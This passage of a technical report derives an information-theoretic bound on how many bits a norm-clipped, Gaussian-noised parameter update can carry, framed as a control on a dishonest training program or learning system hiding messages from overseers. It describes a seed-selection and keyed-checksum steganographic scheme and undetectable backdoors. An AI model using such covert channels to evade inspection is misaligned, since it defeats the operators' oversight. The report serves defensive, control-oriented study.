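# Shannon capacity of a norm-clipped, Gaussian-noised parameter update

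## Clipped and noised updates as a communication channel

A parameter update is the list of changes that training makes to the numbers, or parameters, in a machine-learning model. Before sending an update, a machine's operators can limit its length to a fixed maximum (clipping) and then add random noise from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution to every number in it. The result is a power-limited Gaussian channel, a standard object in information theory. The channel's capacity is the maximum number of bits that any sender can get through it. For a clipped and noised update, the capacity is at most about 0.72/z² bits per export, where z is the strength of the noise relative to the maximum length. When the noise is strong, the capacity is nearly the same for a model with a thousand parameters as for one with a billion.

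### What an update is and why a machine would export one

A neural network turns inputs into outputs using its parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts. The update is the parameters' values after training minus their values before it, a vector with d coordinates, one per parameter. *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models* (McMahan, Ramage and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of a phone keyboard that predicts the next word. Each phone downloads the current model, trains it on what its owner has typed and returns only the update. A server then averages the updates from many phones and adds the average to the shared model. This arrangement is called federated learning, and one such exchange is a round.

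Robotics groups have similar reasons to trade updates instead of recordings. Li, Er and colleagues (2026) point out in *Co-VLA* that robot data is expensive to collect and bulky to move, and that laboratories often can't share it because of ownership. Duan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Open Testbed for Federated Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language-Action Models*, had separate sites train a shared robot-control model on their own demonstrations. Each site sent out only its weight changes and a count of its samples. In simulation, their best model completed 97.5% of trials, against 97.0% for a version trained on pooled data, but pooled training did better on physical robots. *Learning While Deploying* (2026) and *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describe fleets that improve a shared policy from experience gathered on the job, with up to 96 robots in the second.

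Now suppose the operators keep such a robot off the network, perhaps because it handles confidential material or because they do not trust it, or whoever might take control of it, with an open connection. The robot still learns things that other robots could use. An update can share them without a live link, because each round produces one file that a technician can carry out on a drive.

The full update in the study by Duan and colleagues has 3.62 billion parameters and takes up 7.24 gigabytes, which works out to about 58 billion bits. A compact version, made by training only a small add-on to the model, takes up 0.24 gigabytes, or about 1.9 billion bits. That is still enough to store the plain text of several hundred books.

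### Why inspection cannot settle what an update encodes

Inspecting the update file before it is sent is a limited safeguard, because a single coordinate has no meaning that a reader could check. It records only that one parameter changed by, for example, 0.0003. Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to reverse-engineer trained networks, but *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) notes that their methods need the network's internal states while it runs, so the bare weights are not enough. An inspector can add the update to a copy of the model and run that, but *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes interpretability research as limited to toy models and small fragments of larger ones, and a behavioural test covers only the inputs that somebody thought to try.

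Even with better tools, some hidden messages could be undetectable in principle. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) starts from a 2022 proof that a developer can, in some cases, plant a backdoor (a hidden way to control a model's behaviour) that no efficient test can detect unless the tester can break standard cryptography. That theorem does not carry over directly, because a backdoor is not a message. A simpler result from steganography, the craft of hiding messages in innocent-looking material, does. *Provably Secure Universal Steganographic Systems* observes that nobody can tell material with a hidden message from material without one if both have the same probability distribution.

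A program in charge of training can come close to this condition with a simple method. To smuggle out ten bits, it trains about a thousand times from different random seeds, computes a checksum of each result with a secret key that the recipient also holds, and exports a run whose checksum begins with those ten bits. Every candidate came from honest training, so an inspector would find nothing wrong with the exported one. More sophisticated schemes can carry more bits. *Capacity of Steganographic Channels* (2008) puts the limit for perfectly concealed messages on a noiseless channel at the entropy of the ordinary signal, which is roughly its natural unpredictability. Training on messy data with random seeds produces a lot of entropy.

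Information can also be transmitted unintentionally. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, warned that the internal representations of a large network may encode fine details of its training data. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) recounts experiments in which information passed through training data rather than updates. A language model told to be obsessed with cats wrote out sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers sometimes picked up the obsession, although the sequences never mentioned cats.

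Goldwasser and colleagues describe their own problem with the analogy of handwashing, which removes germs that nobody has seen. A limit on information content is a similar precaution, because it holds whether or not there is a message and whether or not anyone could have found it.

### Clipping and noising, step by step

Write u for the raw update and ‖u‖ for its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates. Clipping multiplies the whole vector by

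min(1, S/‖u‖),

where S, the clipping norm, is the greatest length that the operators allow. An update no longer than S passes unchanged. A longer one shrinks to length S exactly and, as *Scaling up Differentially Private Deep Learning with Fast Per-Example Gradient Clipping* (2020) spells out, keeps its direction.

Noising then adds independent Gaussian noise to each coordinate, with mean zero and standard deviation zS, where z is the noise multiplier and S is the clipping norm. For example, if an update has three coordinates, S is 3.5 and z is 2, the noise on each coordinate has a standard deviation of 7. The noise draws below are invented for illustration, and the other results are calculated.

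| | First | Second | Third | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw update | 6 | −2 | 3 | 7 |
| After clipping (times 0.5) | 3 | −1 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Noise | −5.2 | 8.1 | 2.4 | 9.9 |
| Exported update | −2.2 | 7.1 | 3.9 | 8.4 |

Someone who sees only the last row would get the signs of the first two coordinates wrong. Scaling up the raw update would not have helped, because clipping reduces (600, −200, 300) to the same (3, −1, 1.5).

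Changing S alone does not affect how well a full-length update stands out from the noise, because doubling S doubles both the longest permitted update and the noise. *How to DP-fy ML* (2023), a practical guide, therefore describes the noise as essentially a percentage of the maximum length, which is 200% in the example.

Both steps come from differentially private training. Differential privacy is a guarantee that one contribution changes the distribution of a procedure's output only slightly. In symbols, a randomised procedure M satisfies it with parameters ε and δ if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one contribution and any set E of possible outputs,

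Pr[M(D) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ E] + δ.

When ε and δ are small, someone who studies the output can learn little about whether a given contribution was included. Abadi and colleagues achieved this for neural networks by clipping each training example's gradient (the parameter change computed from that example) and adding Gaussian noise to the sum. According to *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026), clipping stops any one record from dominating, and the noise masks its remaining influence. A survey, *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025), calls the method the standard technique for private deep learning.

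McMahan and colleagues moved the clipping from single examples to a user's whole update, and S and z are their symbols for the clipping norm and the noise multiplier. *DP-LAC* (Mehmood, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which fine-tunes language models across many devices in this way, keeps z but uses C for the clipping norm, and many papers use σ for the multiplier. These systems usually add noise to a sum of many clipped contributions, so how well the noise hides a single sender's contribution depends on who clips what and who adds the noise. The simplest case is one machine whose own update is clipped and noised before anyone sees it.

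### Bits, mutual information and capacity

Differential privacy bounds how far one contribution can shift the odds of an output. Measuring how much a reader can learn from an update requires a unit of information. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Entropy extends this measure to uneven odds. It is the average uncertainty about an outcome before one learns it, calculated by adding up p · log₂(1/p) over all outcomes, where p is each outcome's probability. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 89% of the time has an entropy of about half a bit, because one can usually guess the result. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, which is about 1.443 bits.

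Now let a sender transmit a 0 or a 1 down a line that flips 11% of symbols at random. If the sender picks 0 and 1 equally often, the receiver begins with 1 bit of uncertainty about each symbol. On reading a 1, the receiver can be 89% sure that the sender chose 1, which leaves about half a bit. The other half bit is the mutual information: the average reduction in uncertainty about the input once the receiver has seen the output. Tan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning*, write it as I(X;Y) = h(X) − h(X|Y), the entropy of the input minus the entropy that remains given the output. (For quantities that vary continuously, as the coordinates of an update do, an integral replaces the sum in the definition of entropy.)

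Mutual information depends on how often the sender uses each symbol as well as on the line. A sender who transmits 1 nine times out of ten gets only about 0.2 bits per symbol across the same line. Capacity is the largest mutual information that any input distribution can achieve. Here the even split is the best distribution, so the capacity is half a bit per symbol. Shannon proved that codes over long blocks of symbols can transmit at any rate below capacity with almost no errors, and that no code can do so at a rate above it. A thousand symbols on this line can therefore carry about 500 reliable bits.

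At a flip rate of 45%, the capacity falls to about 0.007 bits per symbol, so sending one bit reliably takes about 140 symbols. At 50%, the capacity is zero. Each coordinate of a heavily noised update is like a symbol received at the 45% flip rate, almost all noise with a slight bias towards the true value.

### The update as a channel

The exported update fits the same scheme in one line:

Y = X + Z, with ‖X‖ ≤ S.

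X is the clipped update, Z is the noise vector, whose coordinates are independent Gaussians with standard deviation zS, and Y is what leaves the machine. (Capital Z is the noise itself; small z is the multiplier that sets its strength.)

The sender is whatever determines X. This is normally the training procedure and the data, but in a dishonest case it could be a tampered program or the learning system itself. The channel is the noising step, and the clipping norm limits its inputs. The observer is anyone who reads Y. A cautious analysis assumes that the observer knows everything except the content sent and the noise: the starting model, S, z and any code agreed with the sender beforehand. *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD* (Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle, 2023) similarly assumes an attacker who sees every noised gradient and knows all the training data except the one example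 under attack. The sender must not be able to change X after the clipping or to predict Z.

The squared length of the update corresponds to the power of a radio signal, which is given by the square of its amplitude. In some systems this correspondence is literal. The wireless devices in *Differential Privacy as a Perk* (2025) transmit their clipped updates as radio signals under a limit on average power, and the clipping also serves as power control. The mathematics also applies without radio. *Topology-Aware Differential Privacy in Hierarchical Federated Learning* (2025) finds a Gaussian channel between one participant's data and the observer in an ordinary federated system, where the participant's clipped update shifts the mean of what the observer sees.

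Tan and colleagues take the comparison furthest by treating the exported parameters as a communication channel. Without noise, they find no finite bound on the leak, since an exact real number can hold any amount of information. In practice the file size sets the limit, which was 58 billion bits for the robot model. Gaussian noise makes the capacity finite. They use Shannon capacity, as defined above. The "Bayes' capacity" used in some privacy research, such as *Comparing privacy notions for protection against reconstruction attacks in machine learning* (2025), is a different quantity and is not measured in bits. It ranges from 1 for a channel that leaks nothing to N for one that fully reveals which of N secrets was the input.

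Capacity is a maximum over every way of choosing X within the length limit, so it bounds every possible encoding, including the checksum trick, a message spread thinly over a billion coordinates, and codes that nobody has invented yet. Neither encryption nor a faster computer at either end increases it.

The capacity also limits all the information in the update, whatever its purpose. If the capacity is 5 bits per round, the observer gains on average at most 5 bits per round about everything that shaped the update, including what the robot learned about gripping cups and anything it was hiding. If a hidden message uses the full capacity, none is left for what the robot learned. An operator who reduces the noise to let more of that learning through raises the limit on a hidden message by the same amount.

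## Deriving the capacity formula

In one round, a clipped and noised update can carry at most

C ≤ (d/2) · log₂(1 + 1/(d z²)) bits,

where d is the number of parameters and z is the noise multiplier. The proof combines the limit on the update's length with a few standard facts about entropy.

### Subtracting the noise

Mutual information is symmetric. Seeing the output reduces the observer's uncertainty about the input by exactly as much as knowing the input would reduce the uncertainty about the output. One can therefore write it from the output's side:

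I(X;Y) = h(Y) − h(Y|X).

Here h is differential entropy, the version of entropy for continuous quantities. If somebody tells the observer X, the only thing left to wonder about in Y = X + Z is the noise. Adding a known vector to a random one moves its distribution without spreading it out, so the entropy stays the same. The noise is also independent of X. The second term is therefore just the entropy of the noise:

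I(X;Y) = h(Y) − h(Z).

A single Gaussian coordinate with variance v has an entropy of ½ log₂(2πe·v) bits. The noise consists of d independent coordinates with variance z²S² each, so

h(Z) = (d/2) · log₂(2πe·z²S²).

The sender cannot change this number and can only choose X to make Y as unpredictable as possible. The rest of the proof establishes how unpredictable Y can be.

(Differential entropy has one odd feature. Its value depends on the units, and it can even be negative. Measuring every coordinate on a scale twice as fine adds one bit per coordinate to h(Y) and one bit per coordinate to h(Z), so the difference between them does not change.)

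### How unpredictable the output can be

Clipping keeps ‖X‖ at or below S. The average squared length is then at most S², and this limits how much X can vary. Let K be the covariance matrix of X, which has the variance of each coordinate on its diagonal and the covariances between coordinates elsewhere. The sum of the diagonal, or trace, is the total variance:

tr K = E‖X‖² − ‖E X‖² ≤ S².

The subtracted term is the squared length of the average update, which is predictable and so carries no information. For example, a sender who exports the same vector every time transmits no information, even if that vector has the maximum permitted length.

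Because the noise is independent of X, the covariance matrix of Y is K + z²S²·I, where I is the identity matrix. Among all distributions with a given covariance matrix, the Gaussian has the greatest entropy. To see why, let p be the actual density of Y and q the Gaussian density with the same mean and covariance. The average of log(p/q) under p is never negative, which means that h(p) is at most the average of −log q under p. But log q is a quadratic function of the coordinates, so its average depends only on the mean and the covariance, and those are the same for p and q. The average of −log q is therefore h(q) under either density, and h(p) ≤ h(q). The formula for the entropy of a Gaussian vector then gives

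h(Y) ≤ ½ · log₂[(2πe)^d · det(K + z²S²·I)].

It remains to find the covariance matrix that makes this determinant largest. Any covariance matrix has d perpendicular directions along which the input varies independently of the other directions, in the sense that the covariances between them vanish. The variances along them are its eigenvalues, λ₁ to λ_d. Their sum is the trace, so they add up to at most S². Gaussian noise of equal strength on every coordinate looks the same from every angle, so turning the axes to line up with these directions changes nothing about it. The determinant becomes a product:

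det(K + z²S²·I) = (λ₁ + z²S²) · (λ₂ + z²S²) · … · (λ_d + z²S²).

A product of positive numbers with a fixed sum is largest when the numbers are equal. The worst case for the operator is therefore a sender who spreads the variance evenly, with S²/d in each direction. Subtracting h(Z) gives

I(X;Y) ≤ (d/2) · log₂[(S²/d + z²S²)/(z²S²)] = (d/2) · log₂(1 + 1/(d z²)).

Spreading the signal variance across coordinates raises the bound because adding variance to a single coordinate has diminishing returns. Suppose there are two coordinates, with a total signal variance of 1 and a noise variance of 1 on each coordinate. The bound is ½ log₂ 2, or 0.5 bits, if all the signal variance is on one coordinate, 0.532 bits if it is split 0.9 and 0.1, and 0.585 bits if it is split evenly.

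An observer usually wants to learn something other than X itself, such as the training data or a message that somebody encoded in the update. Such things can affect Y only through X, so by the data-processing inequality, Y contains no more information about them than about X. By the same inequality, no analysis of Y can add information that Y lacks. It makes no difference whether the machine exports the update or the whole new model, since an observer who knows the starting model can subtract it from the new model to get the update.

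### Why the clipping norm drops out

S cancels in the last fraction. The following calculation compares two clipping norms, with d = 100 and z = 1.

| | S = 1 | S = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Greatest signal variance per coordinate, S²/d | 0.01 | 1 |
| Noise variance per coordinate, z²S² | 1 | 100 |
| Ratio of signal to noise | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Entropy of the noise, h(Z) | 204.71 bits | 536.90 bits |
| Greatest entropy of the output, h(Y) | 205.43 bits | 537.62 bits |
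| Difference | 0.718 bits | 0.718 bits |

The last row is easy to check by hand. The natural logarithm of 1.01 is 0.00995, and dividing by 0.693 converts it to 0.01436 bits. Multiplying by 50 gives 0.718 bits for all hundred coordinates together.

A clipping norm of 0.1 therefore does not determine the bound in bits by itself. S affects the bound only when the noise is set independently of S. For example, if the noise standard deviation is fixed at 5, lowering S from 5 to 2.5 raises z from 1 to 2 and reduces the bound for d = 100 from 0.718 bits to 0.180.

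One can also run the formula backwards, from a chosen capacity to the noise that it requires:

z² = 1/[d · (2^(2C/d) − 1)].

For 100 coordinates and a tenth of a bit per round, z has to be about 2.7.

### Generalization error: the bound in 2018

The formula for a Gaussian channel is older than machine learning, but researchers have derived it again for parameter updates at least twice. Pensia, Jog and Loh (2018), in *Generalization Error Bounds for Noisy, Iterative Algorithms*, studied overfitting rather than secrecy. They wanted to bound the generalization error, the difference between a model's average loss on its training data and its average loss on new data.

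Their algorithms update the parameters in small steps. Each step moves the parameters by η·F, where η is a step size and F is a vector of length at most L, and then adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each coordinate. One step can convey at most

(d/2) · log(1 + η²L²/(dσ²)) nats

about the data that it used. The product ηL is the greatest length of a step, so it corresponds to S, and σ corresponds to zS. With these substitutions and a change from nats to bits, the bound is the formula above.

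Pensia and colleagues give a shorter derivation that uses only the mean squared length of the output, not its covariance matrix. In this report's notation, that mean squared length is at most S² + d·z²S². A Gaussian with the same variance on every coordinate has the greatest entropy of all random vectors with a given mean squared length, so one step establishes both the Gaussian shape and the equal variances. The eigenvalue derivation is longer, but it also gives a tighter bound for updates known to vary in only a few directions.

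To relate information to overfitting, Pensia and colleagues use an inequality that Xu and Raginsky published in 2017. For a loss between 0 and 1, it limits the expected generalization error to √(I/(2n)), where n is the number of training examples and I is the mutual information in nats between those examples and the finished model. With 10,000 examples and half a nat, the limit is 0.005, or half a percentage point if the loss is an error rate. Pensia and colleagues acknowledge that although low information rules out serious overfitting, high information does not show that a model has overfitted.

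They point out that F need not be related to the loss function. They mean this as a convenience for designers of training algorithms, but it also means that the one-step bound applies to an exported update whose sender ignores the training task and writes a message instead. Their analysis of many steps adds the condition that the choice of data must not depend on the current parameters, which a dishonest sender could break.

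They also analyse algorithms that use momentum, a running average of past gradients. When the algorithm adds independent noise to the momentum and to the parameters, their bound doubles, because the same gradient appears in both. A machine that exported its optimiser's state alongside its update, with independent noise on each, would likewise give an observer two noisy copies of the same signal.

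A bound of this kind does not require Gaussian noise, but it depends on the noise's shape and size. Pensia and colleagues derive one for noise drawn uniformly from a ball. If the ball's radius equals the signal's maximum length S, their bound is d·log 2 nats, or one bit per parameter. Most of the difference from the Gaussian bound at z = 1 comes from the amount of noise. The ball limits the noise vector's length to S, whereas Gaussian noise with z = 1 has a standard deviation of S on every coordinate and a length of about √d·S. Gaussian noise with a length of about S has z = 1/√d, and the formula then allows d/2 bits, or 1.81 billion bits per round for a robot model with 3.62 billion parameters.

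### Data reconstruction: a capacity for each round

Tan and colleagues came to the problem from privacy. In a data reconstruction attack, somebody who sees a client's updates tries to recover the examples behind them. Their plan was to choose a capacity κ for each round and add enough noise to enforce it. Theorem 2 of their paper tells a client how much noise that takes. If λ₁ to λ_d are the eigenvalues of the update's covariance matrix and σ is the variance of the noise on each coordinate, one round leaks at most

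f(σ) = ½ · Σ ln((λᵢ + σ)/σ) nats.

This is the eigenvalue product from the proof above, before the step that equalizes the variances. Because f strictly decreases as σ increases, exactly one noise level gives f(σ) = κ.

The difficulty is that the eigenvalues change with the model the client is training. The server supplies that model, so Tan and colleagues warn that a malicious server could craft it to make the update leak more. They illustrate how the eigenvalues change using a model with one parameter W and loss W²D, where the data D have mean −1 and variance 1. The gradient, 2WD, has variance 16 at W = 2, so limiting the leak to 1 nat requires a noise variance of 16/(e² − 1), or about 2.5. One training step then moves W to 6, where the gradient's variance is 144. With the same noise, the bound would rise to about 2 nats.

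Their remedy is to add the noise to the training data, whose variances do not change, and then train on the noisy data as usual. The client also avoids computing the eigenvalues of a matrix with as many rows as the model has parameters. This method suits a client that wants to protect its own data and can be trusted to follow the procedure. It does not protect against a dishonest sender, because no noise is added to the update itself before it leaves the machine, and a tampered program can write anything into it.

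Clipping instead keeps the sum of the eigenvalues at or below S², whatever the model or data and even if the server is malicious. An operator can therefore set the noise once, without adjusting it as the eigenvalues change.

### A missing factor of one half

Tan and colleagues do consider clipping, in their analysis of differential privacy. Theorem 4 of their paper states that a procedure that clips gradients to length S and adds Gaussian noise of variance σ has a capacity of at most

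B·S²/σ nats,

where B is the batch size, the number of examples in each training step. For B = 1, the proof follows the same path as the one above. It bounds the trace by S², evens out the eigenvalues and lets d grow without limit.

The published bound is twice as large as it needs to be. Equation 15, which states Theorem 2, has a factor of ½ in front of the sum. With equal eigenvalues it becomes (d/2)·ln(1 + S²/(dσ)). The proof of Theorem 4 instead uses d·ln(1 + S²/(dσ)), and no later step restores the factor. As d grows, this expression rises towards the published bound of S²/σ, but with the ½ included the limit is S²/(2σ). Since σ here stands for z²S², these limits are 1/z² and 1/(2z²) nats, or about 1.44/z² and 0.72/z² bits.

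The theorem is still true, because a number that is at most 0.72 is also at most 1.44. Anyone who relies on it has a larger safety margin than they think. The same error carries over to the second form of the theorem, which substitutes the noise that differential privacy requires for given values of ε and δ. The published limit is B·ε²/(2 log(1.25/δ)), but half that value is also a valid limit.

The factor B comes from averaging. Tan and colleagues treat the B clipped gradients as independent draws, so the variance of their average is 1/B of the variance of one gradient. Averaging divides the noise variance by B², so the signal-to-noise ratio rises by a factor of B. Independence is a reasonable assumption for honest sampling, but a sender who controlled the whole batch could align all the gradients. The factor disappears when the operators clip the exported update as a whole.

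The missing factor of 1/2 also affects an experiment in which Tan and colleagues compared their method with DP-SGD, the standard private training algorithm. They chose four noise levels to give DP-SGD capacities of 100, 200, 300 and 1,500. With S = 1 and batches of 64, the noise multipliers were 0.8, 0.57, 0.46 and 0.2066, which match the published bound (for example, 64/0.8² = 100). The corrected capacities are about half as large, so DP-SGD trained with twice the noise variance that its nominal capacity required.

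Their main finding was that adding noise to the data balanced accuracy and protection better than DP-SGD did. This finding rests on measured accuracy and measured resistance to attacks, neither of which uses the capacity figures. The error therefore does not overturn it, but does mean that runs with equal nominal capacities had different limits on leakage.

### Average power and a hard limit

The proof used clipping only to show that the average squared length is at most S². But clipping imposes a peak constraint, which every input must satisfy, whereas an average-power constraint would let a sender exceed S in some rounds and compensate in others. Every clipped sender also meets the average-power constraint, so the formula is a valid upper bound on capacity. *On the Capacity of Vector Gaussian Channels With Bounded Inputs* (Rassouli and Clerckx, 2014) gives the same upper bound for channels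 with both peak and average-power constraints.

If only average power is limited, the formula gives the exact capacity. A sender reaches it by drawing each coordinate of X from a Gaussian with variance S²/d, because Y is then also Gaussian and the entropy bound becomes an equality. Tan and colleagues note that their bound becomes tighter as batches grow, since averages over larger batches look more Gaussian. But a Gaussian input has no maximum length. With d = 100, its length would exceed S about 48% of the time, and clipping would shorten it to S. The true capacity with clipping must therefore be somewhat lower than the formula gives.

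Finding the true capacity is an open problem in general, but there is a solution for strong noise. In units of the noise's standard deviation, the longest permitted update has length 1/z, and the sender may choose any point in a ball of that radius. Dytso, Al and colleagues (2018) prove in *On the Capacity of the Peak Power Constrained Vector Gaussian Channel* that if 1/z ≤ √d, the best strategy is to choose points uniformly from the surface of the ball. Every update then has the full length S, so only its direction carries information.

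One of their proofs of this condition runs as follows. Let i(x) be the average information that the observer gains when the sender's input is x. Under an optimal strategy, i(x) has the same value at every input that the sender uses, and no other permitted input has a higher value. The sum of the second derivatives of i(x) over all the coordinates equals d minus the average variance of the input that remains once the observer has seen the output. That remaining variance can never exceed the squared radius of the ball, 1/z². If 1/z² is at most d, the sum is never negative, and a function with this property reaches its maximum on the boundary of a region. The sender should therefore use only inputs of full length, and should use all directions equally because the noise and the ball are the same in every direction.

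Clipping gives many honest updates full length too, so an inspector could not pick out an optimal encoder by its length.

### The exact threshold and what lies beyond it

The condition 1/z ≤ √d is sufficient, but a single sphere remains optimal for somewhat weaker noise. Dytso and colleagues found the exact point at which it stops being optimal. Write R for 1/z, N for a vector of d independent Gaussians with variance 1, and x for any point at distance R from the centre. The threshold is the value of R that solves

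∫₀¹ { E[g(√γ·R·‖N‖)²] + E[g(√γ·R·‖√γ·x + N‖)²] } dγ = 1.

The function g(t) = I_{d/2}(t)/I_{d/2−1}(t) is a ratio of two modified Bessel functions of the first kind and lies between 0 and 1. Given y, the best estimate of the input points in the direction of y and has length R·g(R‖y‖), which is close to zero when noise dominates and close to R when the signal is clear. The variable γ scales the signal power from zero to its actual level.

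The first average in the equation is for an input of zero, and the second is for an input of full length. The information from the zero input is R²/2 times the integral of the first average, and the information from the full-length input is R²/2 times (1 minus the integral of the second). These amounts are equal when the two integrals add up to 1. Below the threshold, an update of zero would give the observer less information than a full-length one, so the sender has no reason to use it.

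The equation has no closed-form solution. Dytso and colleagues solved it numerically for up to 35 dimensions. The table below lists some of their thresholds, and its last two columns are calculated from them.

| d | Greatest 1/z at which one sphere is optimal | Smallest such z | Threshold divided by √d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.666 | 0.60 | 1.67 |
| 2 | 2.454 | 0.41 | 1.74 |
| 3 | 3.065 | 0.33 | 1.77 |
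| 10 | 5.789 | 0.17 | 1.83 |
| 35 | 10.957 | 0.09 | 1.85 |

The threshold grows in proportion to √d, and the ratio in the last column approaches 1.861 as d increases. Squaring this limit gives a signal-to-noise ratio of about 3.46 per coordinate, which agrees with Rassouli and Clerckx's earlier numerical estimate of roughly 3.4.

When the noise is weaker than the threshold, using only full-length updates no longer achieves capacity. The optimal inputs then lie on a finite number of concentric spheres centred on zero. Rassouli and Clerckx proved this for any number of dimensions. They wrote a new proof because a paper they cite had questioned the earlier ones for applying a theorem about complex functions without meeting its conditions. The direction is still uniform and independent of the length, but the length now carries information too. Dytso and colleagues showed that the first sphere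 added always has radius zero, which corresponds to an update of zero.

With a single coordinate, the spheres are pairs of points. The best sender uses +S and −S until 1/z reaches about 1.67, then +S, 0 and −S. According to earlier work that Dytso and colleagues describe, these three points remain optimal until 1/z reaches about 2.79, assuming the number of points never jumps by more than one.

For a large model, a single sphere is likely to be optimal. With 3.62 billion parameters, it is certain to be optimal for any z above 0.000017, and noise at or below that level would conceal almost nothing.

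### How close the formula comes

When one sphere is optimal, Dytso and colleagues give an expression for the mutual information, which makes it possible to compare the exact capacity with the formula. Take z = 1. With one coordinate, the optimal sender chooses +S or −S with equal probability, and their expression reduces to

I = 1 − E[ln cosh(1 + N)] nats,

where N is a Gaussian with variance 1. Numerical integration gives 0.3368 nats, or 0.486 bits. The formula gives ½ log₂ 2, or exactly 0.5 bits, so it is too high by about 3%. The same calculation in two and three dimensions shows how fast the gap closes.

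| d | Formula (bits) | Exact capacity (bits) | Gap (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5000 | 0.4859 | 0.0141 |
| 2 | 0.5850 | 0.5821 | 0.0029 |
| 3 | 0.6226 | 0.6216 | 0.0010 |

The gap shrinks as the number of dimensions grows because the coordinates of a random point on a sphere become more like independent Gaussians. In one dimension, the point takes one of two values with equal probability, which is far from Gaussian. In a hundred dimensions, each coordinate is very nearly Gaussian, and the length of a Gaussian vector barely varies. For weak signals, a series expansion gives a gap of a few hundred-thousandths of a bit at d = 10 and a few billionths at d = 100.

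The formula is a poor estimate only when there are few coordinates and little noise. With one coordinate and z close to zero, it exceeds the exact capacity by about 1.05 bits. For a neural network under noise strong enough to hide anything, the formula and the exact capacity are practically equal. Any error is an overestimate, so the formula is a safe upper bound.

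## Why the number of parameters hardly matters

The capacity formula contains d twice, once as a multiplier and once inside the logarithm. When d z² is much greater than 1, the two nearly cancel. Engineers call this the low-SNR regime, because the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of each coordinate is low. What remains is

C ≈ 1/(2 z² ln 2) ≈ 0.72/z² bits per round,

which depends on the noise multiplier alone.

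### The limit and its first correction

Write s for the greatest signal-to-noise ratio per coordinate, so s = 1/(d z²). In nats, the formula is (d/2) · ln(1 + s). For s below 1, the logarithm expands as

ln(1 + s) = s − s²/2 + s³/3 − …

The leading term is (d/2) · s, which equals 1/(2z²) nats, or 0.72/z² bits. Because ln(1 + s) never exceeds s, this limit is also an upper bound for every d.

From the next term, the formula falls short of the limit by a fraction of about s/2, or 1/(2 d z²). At z = 1 and d = 100, the predicted shortfall is 0.5%, and the actual values, 0.7178 and 0.7213 bits, differ by 0.497%. With a million parameters, the shortfall is 0.00005%.

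Clipping limits the update's total energy, its squared length, to S² whether it has a thousand coordinates or a billion, so extra coordinates only spread the same energy thinner. Spreading it increases the total information at first, because adding energy to one coordinate has diminishing returns. But once every coordinate is mostly noise, the information in each is nearly proportional to its energy. Doubling the number of coordinates then roughly halves the information in each, so the total barely changes.

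The noise gains energy as the number of parameters d grows, but the signal does not. With z = 1 and a million parameters, the noise vector is about a thousand times as long as the longest permitted update, but almost all of this noise lies in directions that the observer can ignore. To test whether the sender sent a particular vector, the observer measures Y only along that vector, and the noise along any single direction has standard deviation zS regardless of d. The extra noise makes learning harder, but it does not hide a message any better. A larger model also cannot have a lower capacity than a smaller one with the same z, because the sender could leave the additional parameters unchanged.

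### The bound for different models and noise levels

The table gives the formula's value in bits per round. Bold entries mark the points where d z² = 1.

| z | d = 1 | d = 100 | d = 10⁴ | d = 10⁶ | d = 10⁸ | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.02829 | 0.02885 | 0.02885 | 0.02885 | 0.02885 | 0.02885 |
| 1 | **0.5000** | 0.7178 | 0.7213 | 0.7213 | 0.7213 | 0.7213 |
| 0.1 | 3.329 | **50.00** | 71.78 | 72.13 | 72.13 | 72.13 |
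| 0.01 | 6.644 | 332.9 | **5,000** | 7,178 | 7,213 | 7,213 |
| 0.001 | 9.966 | 664.4 | 33,291 | **500,000** | 717,765 | 721,348 |

At z = 5, a single parameter already gives 98% of the limit, and the other 99,999,999 parameters in the last model together add only about half a thousandth of a bit. The noise multiplier matters far more, because each tenfold reduction in z raises the limit a hundredfold.

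File size is therefore a poor guide to how much information a noised update can carry. The full robot-control update has 3.62 billion parameters, thirty times as many as the compact version, which has about 120 million (0.24 gigabytes at 16 bits per number). At z = 1, their bounds differ by about three billionths of a bit. Even at z = 0.001, the bounds are close, at about 721,200 bits for the full update and 718,400 for the compact one.

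### Where dimension matters again

At d z² = 1, the signal and the noise have equal variance on each coordinate, so the formula gives exactly half a bit per parameter and the total is 69% of the limit. When the noise variance is larger than the signal variance, the bound is closer to the limit, reaching 95% of it at d z² = 10 and 99% at d z² = 50. The bound is only 24% of the limit at d z² = 0.1 and 4.6% at 0.01, where the noise variance is smaller than the signal variance.

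In that lower-noise range, the number of parameters limits the sender, which has plenty of energy but too few coordinates to use it efficiently. In the bottom row of the table, going from ten thousand parameters to a million multiplies the bound by 15, whereas going from a million to a hundred million raises it by only 44%.

Comparing entropies gives the same crossover. *Federated Learning with Local Differential Privacy* (2021) bounds the entropy of a clipped gradient by (d/2) · log(2πe·S²/d), in the notation used here. This bound equals the entropy of the noise when d z² = 1. When d z² is larger, the noise has more entropy than any clipped update can have.

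For the full robot model, the crossover is at z ≈ 0.000017, which is far too little noise to be a safeguard. Anyone who clips and noises a large model's update as a safeguard will therefore use a z above the crossover, where d does not matter.

The number of parameters hardly matters only because clipping limits the length of the whole update. If the operators instead clipped each coordinate to the range −c to c and added noise with a standard deviation of 5c, each coordinate could carry up to 0.028 bits, and a million coordinates could carry about 28,300 bits. When the standard deviation of the noise in each coordinate is 5 times the limit on the whole update's length, the million coordinates together can carry at most 0.029 bits. *Privacy Aware Learning* (2012) studies per-coordinate limits with a different form of noise. If no coordinate of the gradient exceeds L, holding the mutual information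 to a chosen level I requires a noise level of about L·√(d/I), where d is the number of parameters. For the same I, a model with a million parameters therefore needs a thousand times the noise level that a single parameter would need.

### The minimum energy per bit

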